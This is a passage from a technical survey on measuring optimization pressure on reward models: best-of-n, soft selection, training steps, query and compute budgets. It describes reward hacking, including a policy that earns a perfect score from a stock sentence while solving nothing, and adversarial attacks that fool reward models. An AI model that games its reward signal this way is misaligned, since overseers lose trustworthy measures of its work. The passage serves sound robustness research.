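Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimator. It starts from the winner's probability under the reference policy, $\varepsilon$, and the chance that a response this likely turns up among n draws, $s = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Writing $K_n$ for the value that the simple formula gives, the estimate is

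$$s\,\log\frac{s}{\varepsilon} + (1-s)\Big[K_n + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)\Big]$$

This is the exact KL divergence when the top-scoring response has probability $\varepsilon$ and each of the others is very rare. The tester averages it over several top-scoring responses. This average never exceeds the simple formula, and it was close to the true KL divergence in the paper's numerical examples. It is conjectured not to fall below the true value on average, which tens of thousands of random trials support but nobody has proved.

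The estimator handles repeated responses but assumes that different responses never have the same score, so it fails when they tie. In the phrase example, each response containing the phrase is very rare on its own, so at n = 60,000 the estimator would return about 10 nats instead of 6.91. Setting $\varepsilon$ to the frequency of the whole tied group, 0.001, gives the correct value, and a tester can find that frequency by counting.

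### The win rate against the reference policy

Many papers report how often the optimized policy's response outscores a fresh response from the reference policy, counting a tie as half a win. For best-of-n, this compares the best of n draws with one additional draw. Without ties, each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to score highest, so the win rate is n/(n+1). Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound and that ties lower the rate. In the two-answer example, the win rate never exceeds 75%.

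The win rate can be at most 80% with 4 samples, 94% with 16 and 98.5% with 64. Going from 64 samples to 1,000 raises this ceiling by only 1.4 percentage points, although the KL divergence nearly doubles, so the win rate can't be used to tell moderate pressure from heavy pressure.

Win rate can't distinguish a good reward model from a bad one when it is measured with that same reward model. Any reward model without ties, even one that scores at random, gives best-of-n a win rate of n/(n+1) against a single sample from the reference policy. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) contrasts this with the loss in true reward, which can grow in proportion to $\varepsilon_{\rm RM}\sqrt{n}$, where $\varepsilon_{\rm RM}$ is the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's responses.

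The square root arises because the error can be concentrated on a small fraction of responses. Suppose the root-mean-square error is 0.1, in standard deviations of gold reward, and all of it falls on a fraction 1/n of responses. The error on those responses must then be $0.1\sqrt{n}$, or 0.8 at n = 64 and 3.2 at n = 1,000. If the error makes the reward model score them highest, best-of-n returns one of them about 63% of the time. A reward model with a small average error can therefore fail badly at large n if the error falls on the worst possible responses.

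### Reading every n from one pool

The obvious way to plot a robustness curve is to run best-of-n many times at each value of n. That wastes samples, since each run of best-of-1,000 uses 1,000 responses to produce one gold score. An appendix to *WebGPT* (2021) describes a better method. Draw a single pool of N responses, sort them by proxy reward from worst to best, and let $G_i$ be the gold reward of the response in position $i$. The estimate for best-of-n is

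$$\hat{R}_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, G_i$$

The weight of response $i$ is the share of all possible groups of n responses that it would win. It wins a group when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses ranked below it. For example, a pool of 4 has six possible pairs (n = 2). The best response wins three of them, the next two, the next one and the worst none, so the weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. The same pool gives an unbiased estimate for every n up to the pool size N.

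The pool size needed depends on how the weights are spread across responses. In a pool of N responses, the top one has weight n/N. When N is much larger than n, the estimate is about as noisy as a plain average of 2N/n gold scores. A pool of 12,600 responses gives the equivalent of about 390 scores at n = 64, but only 25 at n = 1,000 and one at n = 12,600. Keeping the equivalent of 50 scores per prompt takes about 25n responses, which is 1,600 for n = 64, 25,000 for n = 1,000 and 1.5 million for n = 60,000.

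Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise, so a tester who needs only the average can use smaller pools. For a single prompt, a pool that is too small gives misleading estimates. For example, the true average gold reward for the phrase reward model at n = 1,000 is 1.19. With 37% probability, a pool of 1,000 responses lacks the phrase, and the estimate is typically around 3.2. Otherwise, a response with the phrase is selected, and its gold reward averages 0. The curve also looks misleadingly smooth, because neighboring values of n reuse the same responses, and one fluke at the top of the ranking shifts the whole right-hand end.

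*WebGPT* used a second reward model, trained on separate data, as the gold score in place of human judgment. Its predictions matched human preferences well up to n = 64. According to the appendix, it would overestimate them for large enough n, because the second model also has errors and selection would eventually favor samples that it overrates.

### What n samples cannot reach

A response that the reference policy writes with probability $p$ turns up among n draws with probability

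$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A 95% chance of seeing a defect that occurs in a fraction $p$ of responses requires about $3/p$ samples. On a single prompt, 64 draws reliably find only defects that occur in at least 4.6% of responses, and 1,000 draws only those that occur in at least 0.3%. Gradient search can find much rarer responses. The near-nonsense string that Kwa and colleagues found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model, so producing it by sampling would take around $10^{582}$ draws.

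Testing on many prompts makes a rare defect more likely to appear in the samples, but it can still be hard to notice in the average. Suppose a phrase like the one in the example occurs in one response out of 10,000, and a tester runs best-of-64 on 500 prompts. Among the 32,000 samples, the phrase will probably appear about three times and be selected each time. Three bad selections out of 500 lower the average gold reward by about 0.015 standard deviations, which is too small to see on a robustness curve. A tester could still catch them by reading the selected responses with the largest gap between proxy and gold reward.

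If a product keeps the best of 64 answers for each of a million prompts, about 6,400 of the chosen answers will contain the phrase. At n = 1,000, an answer with the phrase would be selected for 9.5% of prompts, lowering average quality by about 0.3 standard deviations. A reward model can therefore be robust on average at n = 64 but still select some bad answers, and that average can be a poor guide to its robustness at n = 1,000.

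The probability $p$ depends on the reference policy and the prompt as well as on the reward model. Lowering the sampling temperature makes a language model favor its most likely words, which usually makes rare phrases rarer, so 1,000 draws cover a smaller range of outputs. A prompt that invites a rare phrase can make it common. A claim about $n$ therefore needs to specify the reference policy, its sampling settings and the prompts.

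A good result at n = 1,000 is weak evidence about training, because an exploit only has to be sampled a few times before it starts to spread. Whether a run finds one depends on the total number of responses sampled during the run, which can be far more than 1,000.

### Softer selection

Overoptimization by selection also occurs on tasks where correctness is easy to check. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that accuracy rose and then fell as best-of-n drew more samples. One response is to select less sharply, which changes what n measures.

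Soft best-of-n draws n responses as before, but picks response $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its proxy reward. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is uniform, which is the same as sampling from the reference policy. As $\beta$ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n. If n grows while $\beta$ stays fixed, it approaches exponential tilting.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the tilted policy to the soft best-of-n policy is at most $\sinh^2(\beta/2)/n$. At n = 1,000, the bound is 0.04 nats for $\beta = 5$. For $\beta = 10$ it is 5.5 nats, which guarantees almost nothing. Sharp tilting (large $\beta$) needs many samples because the best responses must be among those drawn before the procedure can favor them.

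With soft selection, n no longer determines the pressure. For rewards between 0 and $R$, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, derive the bound

$$K \le \log\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)e^{-\beta R}}$$

As n grows, the bound approaches $\beta R$ but never exceeds it. With $\beta R = 2$, increasing n from 16 to 1,000 raises the bound from 1.66 to 1.99 nats, while the figure for ordinary best-of-n rises from 1.84 to 5.91. For this method, reporting n without $\beta$ therefore gives very little information about the KL divergence.

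Soft selection also loses the main advantage of best-of-n, that only the order of the scores matters. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so the same $\beta$ can select more or less sharply depending on the reward model's scale. Replacing each score with its percentile removes the effect of scale. With percentiles and $\beta = 10$, soft selection returns the four-word phrase about 1% of the time however many samples it draws, compared with 99.3% for best-of-5,000. Two of the papers on soft best-of-n use λ with opposite meanings. With rewards between 0 and 1, λ = 0.1 gives sharp selection in one and nearly random choice in the other.

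Whether soft selection helps depends on the reward model. Aminian and colleagues generated responses with a 1-billion-parameter model and selected among them with a strong and a weak reward model, using a language model to judge true quality. With the weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and soft selection reduced the fall. Their theory also supports sharp selection when the proxy is accurate and some softness when it isn't. However, the theory compares upper bounds on the loss, so it shows when soft selection has the better guarantee, but not that it earns the higher reward.

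*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of best-of-n with a single setting, $\mu$. Best-of-Poisson draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds 1, and uses the result as n. It uses $\mu + 1$ samples on average, and the density of the winner's percentile $u$ is $(\mu u + 1)e^{\mu(u-1)}$. This is very close to exponential tilting on percentiles, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 nats higher at the same average percentile.

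Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of samples and keeps the one with the highest reward. With an average of 16 samples, its KL divergence is 1.78 nats, close to the 1.84 nats of ordinary best-of-n with exactly 16. A tester can use it to imitate KL-penalized training at many penalty strengths without training a model for each one.

Khalaf and colleagues also tune the budget with HedgeTune, an algorithm that uses responses with both proxy and gold scores to find the n, $\mu$ or $\beta$ at which gold reward stops rising. They tested it with proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, using pools of 12,600 responses for each of 800 prompts. The tuned settings stopped at the peak when gold reward rose and then fell, and the best setting was no selection when the proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout. In a simulation with 60,000 responses to one prompt, they reversed the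 proxy's ranking of the top 5%. Tuned soft selection then gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onward.

The tuning relies on a theorem that the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose that in the phrase example one response in 100,000 is excellent and scores even higher than the phrase. The true reward then rises until n is in the hundreds, collapses by n = 5,000 as the phrase takes over, and rises again once n reaches the hundreds of thousands. Adding a constant and cutting off extreme values makes the reward non-negative and bounded without changing this pattern. A single peak is a reasonable guess for most reward models, but finding one doesn't rule out another change of direction at larger n.

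### Quantilizers and repeated selection

An older proposal, the quantilizer, builds the limit on selection into the agent's design. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined it in work announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. By any measure of harm, its action's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of an action drawn from the base distribution, or ten times for $q = 0.1$. Best-of-10 has the same guarantee, since it can't make any response more than ten times as likely. Quantilizers achieve the highest expected utility that such a guarantee allows.

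Beirami and colleagues analyze a sampling method that draws responses one at a time and keeps the first whose score reaches a threshold. If a fraction $q$ of responses qualify, the method needs $1/q$ draws on average and has a KL divergence of $\log(1/q)$. At an average of 16 draws, its KL divergence is 2.77 nats and its win rate is 96.9%, compared with 1.84 nats and 94.1% for best-of-16.

The same number of samples applies different pressure under different selection rules. The threshold rule gains more reward per sample, but best-of-n gains more per nat of KL divergence. A tester can estimate the threshold rule's KL divergence without knowing any probabilities. If the rule stops at draw $M$, the sum $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{M-1}$ (zero if $M = 1$) is an unbiased estimate in nats.

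A quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution, and MIRI notes that it does badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad outcomes. It also does badly in repeated decisions, because the guarantee applies to each decision separately. If an agent picks from the top 12.5% of actions in each of two decisions, a harmful pair of actions can become 64 times as likely. If it picks from the top 12.5% of pairs instead, a harmful pair becomes at most 8 times as likely.

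Best-of-n has the same problem in long conversations. If a chatbot keeps the best of 16 whole conversations, its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 1.84 nats, and no conversation becomes more than 16 times as likely. If it instead keeps the best of 16 replies at each of ten turns, the KL divergence can reach 18.4 nats, and a conversation can become up to about a trillion times as likely. The divergence also compounds when the chatbot selects one block of text at a time within a response. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence to selecting among whole responses, with an n ten times smaller.

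## Training steps, reward model queries and compute

Training against a reward model changes the policy's weights a little at a time, whereas best-of-n leaves them unchanged. Developers usually report the effort of training as a number of steps, which the training script already counts. Unlike n in best-of-n, a step count is little use for estimating KL divergence unless the reader knows what each step did.

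### What one step contains

In one step, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch and the reward model scores them. An optimizer then moves the weights, $\theta$, in the direction given by the average over those responses of

$$\big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $b(x)$ is a baseline, an estimate of the expected score on that prompt. Training makes responses that score above the baseline more likely and the rest less likely. In RLOO, a common algorithm, each response's baseline is the average score of the other responses to the same prompt.

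Several settings change how far one step moves the policy:

- The learning rate multiplies the update. Values differ between papers even for similar models.
- The batch size and the number of responses per prompt determine how noisy the update is. With k responses per prompt, the gap between a score and its RLOO baseline has a variance of $1 + \frac{1}{k-1}$ times that of a single score, which is 2 for k = 2 and 1.33 for k = 4.
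- Clipping limits the change from one step to the next. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm that Gao and colleagues used, stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved too far from its value under a recent policy. Gao and colleagues note that this also makes the KL divergence from the starting policy grow much more slowly.
- A KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference policy, and the pull gets stronger as the policy moves away.
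- The scale of the reward matters if there is a KL penalty, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty's coefficient. Without a penalty it matters little under Adam, the usual optimizer, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradient.
- Some training scripts reuse each batch for several updates, so "240 steps" may mean 240 batches or 240 updates.

### How KL divergence grows with steps

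Let $\Delta$ be the total change in the weights since training began. While the change is small,

$$K \approx \tfrac12\, \Delta^\top F \Delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\nabla \log \pi_0 \,(\nabla \log \pi_0)^\top\right]$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small weight change in each direction affects the policy's probabilities. There is no term linear in $\Delta$ because K is zero at the starting point and can't be negative, so the starting point is a minimum.

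Now suppose each step moves the weights by a constant drift $v$ plus independent noise with covariance $\Sigma$. After $t$ steps the average KL divergence is

$$K \approx \tfrac12\, t^2\, v^\top F v + \tfrac12\, t\, \mathrm{tr}(F\Sigma)$$

The drift's contribution to K grows with the square of the step count, because successive steps point the same way. The noise's contribution grows only in proportion to the step count, because random steps partly cancel. If the drift adds 0.0002 nats in one step and the noise adds 0.002, each contributes 0.02 nats after 10 steps. After 100 steps, the drift has contributed 2 nats and the noise 0.2. A larger batch shrinks the noise term but not the drift term. Doubling the learning rate doubles both the drift and the noise in each step, which quadruples K.

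Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, K grew approximately with the square of the step count, as expected from steady drift. Doubling the number of steps in an unpenalized run therefore multiplies K by about four, whereas doubling n in best-of-n adds only 0.7 nats. With a penalty, K rose more slowly, and under the heavier penalties it leveled off. After the same number of steps, a policy with 6 billion parameters had moved less far from its starting point than one with 1.2 billion.

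The square-root bound shows where a penalized run should stop. If a policy gains $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ in reward at a KL divergence of K and pays a penalty of $\lambda K$, the total is highest at

$$K^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda^2}$$

With σ = 1, a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 50 nats, and a coefficient of 0.02 gives 1,250. Training steps after the KL divergence plateaus add no pressure, so runs of 500 and 5,000 steps can be equivalent tests. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty had much the same effect on gold reward as early stopping, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings.

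A weak KL penalty may have almost no effect. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used a coefficient of 0.001 in runs where K typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was typically below 0.1 points of score. A gap of 0.1 points predicts that humans would prefer the higher-scoring response only 52.5% of the time. The paper also reported that the reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of K. This fits the local approximation, in which the reward changes in proportion to $\Delta$ and K in proportion to $\Delta^2$. The researchers guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward for a given K. The square-root bound is a proven limit of that shape for sub-Gaussian rewards.

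K has an exact cap per step if each update finds the policy that maximizes the reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting policy, possibly with an extra penalty for moving away from the previous policy. Such an update can't increase the penalty by more than it increases the reward, because keeping the previous policy would then score higher. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) uses this to show that the KL divergence of the next-token distribution is at most $r_{\max}(t-1)/\lambda$ for the $t$-th policy, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and the starting policy counts as the first. With a maximum reward of 1 and λ = 0.1, the cap rises by 10 nats per token with every update, so it is useless as an estimate. Real training steps also don't find the exact maximum.

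The quadratic growth in K must also end once a policy has converged on an exploit. If training makes the policy write the four-word phrase in every response and changes nothing else, K stays at 6.9 nats no matter how many more steps follow.

### Why a flat reward model can look robust

The update depends on the gap between each score and the baseline, so if a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, the policy hardly changes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this effect through reward variance, the variance of the scores across the policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two such responses.

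Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least a constant times $V^{-1/3}$, where V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. This holds for both the proxy reward and the gold reward. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The proof relies on the higher derivatives also being small when V is small, because otherwise a gradient that starts small could grow quickly during training.

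Accuracy does not determine how fast training raises the gold reward, because it depends only on how the reward model ranks responses. The researchers tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a larger reward model as the gold reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the gold reward's scores without changing the ranking. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but its reward variance was 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the others. Gold reward rose significantly more slowly under it than under less accurate models.

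Across the six models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward after one pass through the data. Its correlation with the gain in gold reward was 0.83, which rose to 0.94 when variance was averaged with accuracy. Six models are too few for the exact figures to be reliable, but the ordering is clear. During roughly the first two passes, one proxy raised gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. In longer runs, gold reward under a proxy leveled off sooner and sometimes fell.

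Razin and colleagues studied how fast rewards rise, but slow training also delays the fall in gold reward. Suppose two reward models rank all responses identically, including the same overrated phrase, but the gaps between rewards are a tenth as large in the second. Best-of-n gives them identical robustness curves. In training with the same KL penalty, the plateau $K^*$ is 100 times lower for the second model. In a test that stops at 200 steps, gold reward could collapse under the first model and hold steady under the second, although both have the same defect.

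Rescaling the scores fixes this case but not every case. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to responses with the phrase and 0 to all others. When the policy writes the phrase in one of every 1,000 responses, the reward variance is about 0.001. When it writes the phrase in half of them, the variance is 0.25, about 250 times as large. Training starts slowly and then accelerates, so a test with a small step limit can end before the policy has changed much.

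The theory assumes very small, plain gradient steps. In a run without a KL penalty, Adam would largely cancel an overall shrinkage of the scores, so the slowdown should be weaker than the theorem suggests. The theorem also applies to a particular pair of reward model and starting policy. Razin and colleagues trained several starting policies against four public reward models, and the reward model that raised gold reward the most varied with the starting policy. A step count measured with one starting policy therefore may not carry over to another.

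Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, show one way to control for flatness. They trained reward models on adversarial examples, then trained policies against these hardened models and against the ordinary versions. Before each run they rescaled the scores using their mean and standard deviation on responses from the starting policy, and during training they rescaled each batch's differences from the baseline. Policies trained against the hardened models still tended to have a lower KL divergence per token for the same amount of training. A language model judge also preferred these policies, by 46.5% to 42.5% in one typical comparison, with the rest ties. Because the rescaling removes differences in overall spread, the lower divergence is probably due to the hardened models having fewer exploits for the policies to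 find.

### A claim stated in steps

Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, trains an attack policy to find responses that a reward model overrates, then retrains the reward model with those responses marked as the worse ones. In their introduction, Bukharin and colleagues write that a policy can train against the retrained reward model for three times as many steps without reward hacking (exploiting the reward model's errors). In their experiments on real preference data, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model.

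Those claims differ slightly, because a policy can pass its best point and decline for a long time while still beating the model it started from. The second criterion therefore does not measure when gold reward began to fall. In the synthetic setting, where a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward, hardening improved the best policy only slightly, and most of the benefit came from a smaller decline afterwards.

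The KL divergence added by "two to three times as many steps" depends on how K grew with the step count. If K grew with the square of the step count at the same rate in both runs, the attack on the hardened model took four to nine times as many nats. If a penalty had already made K level off, the extra steps added almost nothing to it. If hardening also made the reward model flatter, K may have been no larger after three times the steps than at the end of the ordinary run.

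The same paper compares its attack with a baseline that overtrains a policy for three times the best number of steps. This came to 150 steps in the synthetic setting, where the best stopping point was 50, and 240 steps on real data, which implies a best stopping point of 80. Even after this much training, the policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks such as too much formatting. On held-out prompts in the synthetic setting, it fooled the reward model 7.6% of the time by the loose criterion and 1.3% by the strict one.

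Readers need the settings behind a step count to reuse it. The table compares the settings that Bukharin and colleagues list with those of Tamber and colleagues. Both groups trained an 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Setting | Bukharin and colleagues | Tamber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Batch size | 64 | 128 prompts |
| Responses per prompt | 4 | 4 |
| KL coefficient | not in the list of hyperparameters | 0.01 or 0.02 |
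| Length of the run | 240 steps when overtrained | about 640 steps |

If drift dominates and everything else is equal, K depends on the learning rate times the number of steps, so 100 steps at the first learning rate give the same K as 167 at the second. Here, though, the batch sizes and algorithms differ. The reader also needs to know the starting policy, the prompts, the limit on response length, the spread of the scores under the starting policy, how often the researchers checked gold reward, and who or what judged it. A plot of K against steps would make much of this information unnecessary.

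### Counting queries

A query is one scoring of one response by the reward model under test, so best-of-n uses n queries per prompt. Counting queries suits attacks where the attacker can send text to a reward model and read the scores but can't see the weights. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* trains a policy this way, using only the returned scores. It sets the KL penalty to zero, so nothing in the objective limits KL divergence. Queries or training steps are therefore the natural way to state the attack's budget.

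Definitions of a query vary a little. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, counts forward passes (single runs of the network), and one forward pass can score a batch of texts. Scores from other models don't count as queries to the model under test. Bukharin and colleagues, for example, train an attack policy to earn a high score from the target reward model and a low one from a second reward model, so each response requires one query to the target and one scoring by the second model.

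Two kinds of queries need separate totals. Some attacks spend all their queries on the prompt at hand, as best-of-n and word substitution do. A trained attacker spends most of its queries once, during training, and then needs only a few for each new prompt. If training takes $Q$ queries and each of N prompts then takes $q$ more, the amortized cost per prompt is

$$\frac{Q}{N} + q$$

The 4 attempts per prompt that Bukharin and colleagues counted for their trained attacker leave out this training, while word substitution had 50 attempts, or 100 by the appendix's figure for the synonym method. The paper doesn't give a step count for the attack policy in its text, but it reports that training took about as long as an ordinary policy run, so the 240-step run gives a rough idea of the cost. Reading the batch of 64 as prompts, and assuming that this run used the listed settings, the total is

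$$64 \text{ prompts} \times 4 \text{ responses} \times 240 \text{ steps} = 61{,}440 \text{ queries}$$

Spread over the 128 test prompts, training takes 480 queries per prompt, and the 4 attempts bring the total to 484. The trained attacker therefore uses five to ten times as many queries as word substitution, although it uses 12 to 25 times fewer if only the attempts are counted. If the batch size of 64 refers to responses, training takes 15,360 queries, or 120 per prompt.

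The comparison reverses as the attacker is used on more prompts. It averages 65 queries per prompt over 1,000 prompts, including training. This average matches 50 attempts per prompt at about 1,340 prompts, and 100 attempts at 640. These figures assume that the trained attacker still works on new prompts, as it did in the synthetic setting. Attacks found on one of the three public models transferred weakly or not at all to the others, so the attacker has to be trained again for each new reward model.

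An attacker with 480 queries per prompt could run best-of-480 instead of training, which would reach a KL divergence of at most 5.2 nats on each prompt. In training, what the policy learns on one prompt changes what it writes on all the others. Two attacks with equal query counts can therefore differ greatly in KL divergence and in what they find.

Long searches over a single text can take far more queries. Tamber and colleagues edited each rejected response to try to raise its score above that of the preferred response. Their search kept the 16 best versions and scored 256 new candidates per step for up to 512 steps, or as many as 131,072 queries per text.

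They also show how a smaller query budget changes the results for a retriever, a model that scores how relevant a passage is to a search. With at most 8,192 queries per text, simple character and word edits succeeded 72% of the time against the ordinary retriever and 9% of the time against a hardened one. With at most 131,072 queries, the rates were 99.7% and 78%. Hardening lowered the success rate under both budgets, but under the smaller one it looked like a nearly complete defense.

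### What a gradient step is worth

An attacker who has the reward model's weights can use a single gradient to estimate how every possible one-token swap would change the score. For a 100-token text and Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, checking every swap individually would take about 12.8 million queries. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), a study of attacks on chatbots, estimates that the backward pass that computes the gradient takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. A gradient needs both passes, so it takes about as much compute as three queries.

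A gradient gives linear estimates of how token swaps change the reward, and these are inexact because swapping a token is a large jump. If they were exact, one gradient would replace millions of queries. Instead, attackers use the gradient to pick promising swaps and then score those swaps with ordinary queries. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known search of this kind, does this at every step. A "gradient step" in a published budget therefore usually includes many queries, and the number of queries should be reported with the budget.

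Tamber and colleagues' editing attacks can be compared by step count because they all used the same search and differed only in how they proposed edits. The table shows the average number of steps each attack needed against models without adversarial training, counting failures as 512 steps.

| How the attack proposes edits | Retriever | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random character and word edits | 62.7 | 97.9 |
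| Swaps suggested by a language model | 33.9 | 48.6 |
| Swaps suggested by the gradient | 16.2 | 93.8 |

Against the retriever, one gradient-guided step achieved about as much as four steps of random edits or two steps with a language model's suggestions. Against the reward model, the gradient was hardly better than random edits, and the language model's suggestions succeeded in about half as many steps. The kinds of edits differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of gradients, but it does show that white-box access (seeing the weights) doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. It also shows that a conversion between methods' step counts measured on one model can be badly wrong for another.

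Iteration counts also don't show what the search was allowed to change. Tiwari and colleagues ran 1,000 gradient iterations to find one sequence of added tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed math solutions at once. If each iteration processes all eight, that is 8,000 gradients, which take about as much compute as 24,000 forward passes. Against a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, 100 added tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95. They also raised the scores of eight solutions not used in the search, from 0.31 to 0.92. The same search against a 7-billion-parameter model from a different family, Qwen, lowered the average score from 0.66 to 0.44.

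By that test, the Qwen model is more robust. Yet when the researchers trained a policy against it with reinforcement learning, the policy reached a perfect reward score within 100 steps and got no problems right. It had learned to write one stock sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step.

The difference probably comes from what each attack could change. This reward model scores a solution by its worst step, and the gradient search had to leave the flawed steps in place, so raising the scores of other steps helped little. The policy could omit the flawed steps along with the rest of the solution. More gradient iterations might not have found this exploit, because the search could not remove text.

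### Compute as a common currency

Steps, queries and gradients all consume computation, which makes compute the obvious common unit. Researchers usually count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic that a neural network performs. The N-gram perplexity study uses a standard estimate for a forward pass:

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 2 \times \text{tokens processed} \times \text{number of parameters}$$

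Scoring a prompt and response totaling 500 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about 8 trillion FLOPs, and computing a gradient takes about 24 trillion. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which tests attacks on chatbots, measures pressure as the running total of FLOPs used in an attack, averaged across prompts. It argues that FLOPs put gradient steps, calls to an attacking model and queries to the target on one scale, and that the count doesn't depend on the type of GPU or how the software groups the work.

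Counting FLOPs can make very different attacks comparable. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) calculates that one GCG step against an 8-billion-parameter chat model requires $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs, while sampling a 256-token response requires $3.8 \times 10^{12}$. One step therefore uses as much compute as about 87 responses.

If search against a reward model of the same size takes about the same compute, best-of-60,000 (including the scoring) takes about as much as 1,400 GCG steps. Best-of-60,000 stays within 10 nats of the reference policy, but token search can end at a string like the one that Kwa and colleagues found, which sampling would never reach in practice. Attacks that use the same compute can therefore depart from the reference policy by very different amounts, so compute doesn't measure optimization pressure.

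Compute also varies with model size. A budget of $10^{17}$ FLOPs allows 12,500 queries of 500 tokens to an 8-billion-parameter reward model, but only about 1,400 to a 70-billion-parameter one. A comparison at equal FLOPs therefore tests the larger model less thoroughly, and that model may look more robust simply because each query takes more compute. This comparison suits a defender who wants to know how much compute an attack will take, but not a developer who will train a policy for a fixed number of steps regardless of compute.

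*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compares the compute used to attack language models of many sizes with the compute used to pretrain them. For the models in the paper, a given number of attack iterations should use the same share of pretraining compute at every size. The researchers relied on this to correct for a bug that had sometimes undercounted the FLOPs of attacks run on several GPUs.

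The size of the attacker's policy similarly distorts compute as a measure of attack effort. Gao and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter policy needs about five times as much compute per step as their 1.2-billion-parameter policy and moves less far from its starting point in each step. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Measuring effort in compute would therefore make the reward model look several times more robust against the larger policy, even though the results are nearly the same in KL divergence.

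GPU hours add the hardware to these differences. Bukharin and colleagues report 224 hours on A100 GPUs for ordinary training and 672 for Adv-RM with two rounds of hardening. The figures break down as follows:

| Stage | A100 hours each | Ordinary training | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a reward model | 32 | 1 | 3 |
| Training an attack policy | 192 | 0 | 2 |
| Training the final policy | 192 | 1 | 1 |
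| Total A100 hours | | 224 | 672 |

The threefold total describes the compute used by the defense. One attack takes 192 A100 hours, or 1.5 hours for each of the 128 test prompts. Tamber and colleagues' most compute-intensive robustness test, the gradient-guided search on a 3-billion-parameter reward model, took about 24 hours on one H100, a newer GPU, or about five minutes for each of 300 responses. The two figures are not directly comparable because the GPUs, reward model sizes, attacks and success criteria differ.

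Counting FLOPs only partly removes the dependence on hardware. An attack that uses fewer FLOPs may still take longer, because generating a response one token at a time usually keeps a GPU much less busy than scoring many finished texts at once. Best-of-n does a lot of generating, and gradient search does a lot of scoring. *Risk Under Pressure* points out that multiplying FLOPs by a factor that depends on the hardware or the contract gives energy, time or money, and concludes that rankings by FLOPs carry over to them. That holds if the factor is the same for every part of an attack, but it often isn't.

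Compute totals, like query counts, should separate finding an attack from using it. *AdversariaLLM* records the two separately, because some attacks use almost all their compute on search while others use it on repeated sampling. Without that separation, a list of ready-made attacks counts as zero FLOPs, as the N-gram perplexity study acknowledges. The study defends its metric by arguing that developers will probably patch published attacks, so such lists won't stay useful for long. This defense is weaker for a reward model with public weights, because anyone who has already downloaded it has a fixed copy. A 100-token string that took 1,000 iterations to find will keep raising that copy's scores without further search.

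## Edit distance and other limits on changing a text

The gradient search that failed against the Qwen reward model could add tokens to a solution but not remove any. A rule like that limits how far the final text can differ from the starting text, however many queries the search uses. It suits an attacker who wants a particular text, such as a wrong answer, to get a high score.

Edit distance, the usual measure, also goes by the name Levenshtein distance. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, define it recursively. Write $|S|$ for the length of a text, $s_1$ for its first symbol and $S_{2:}$ for the rest. Then

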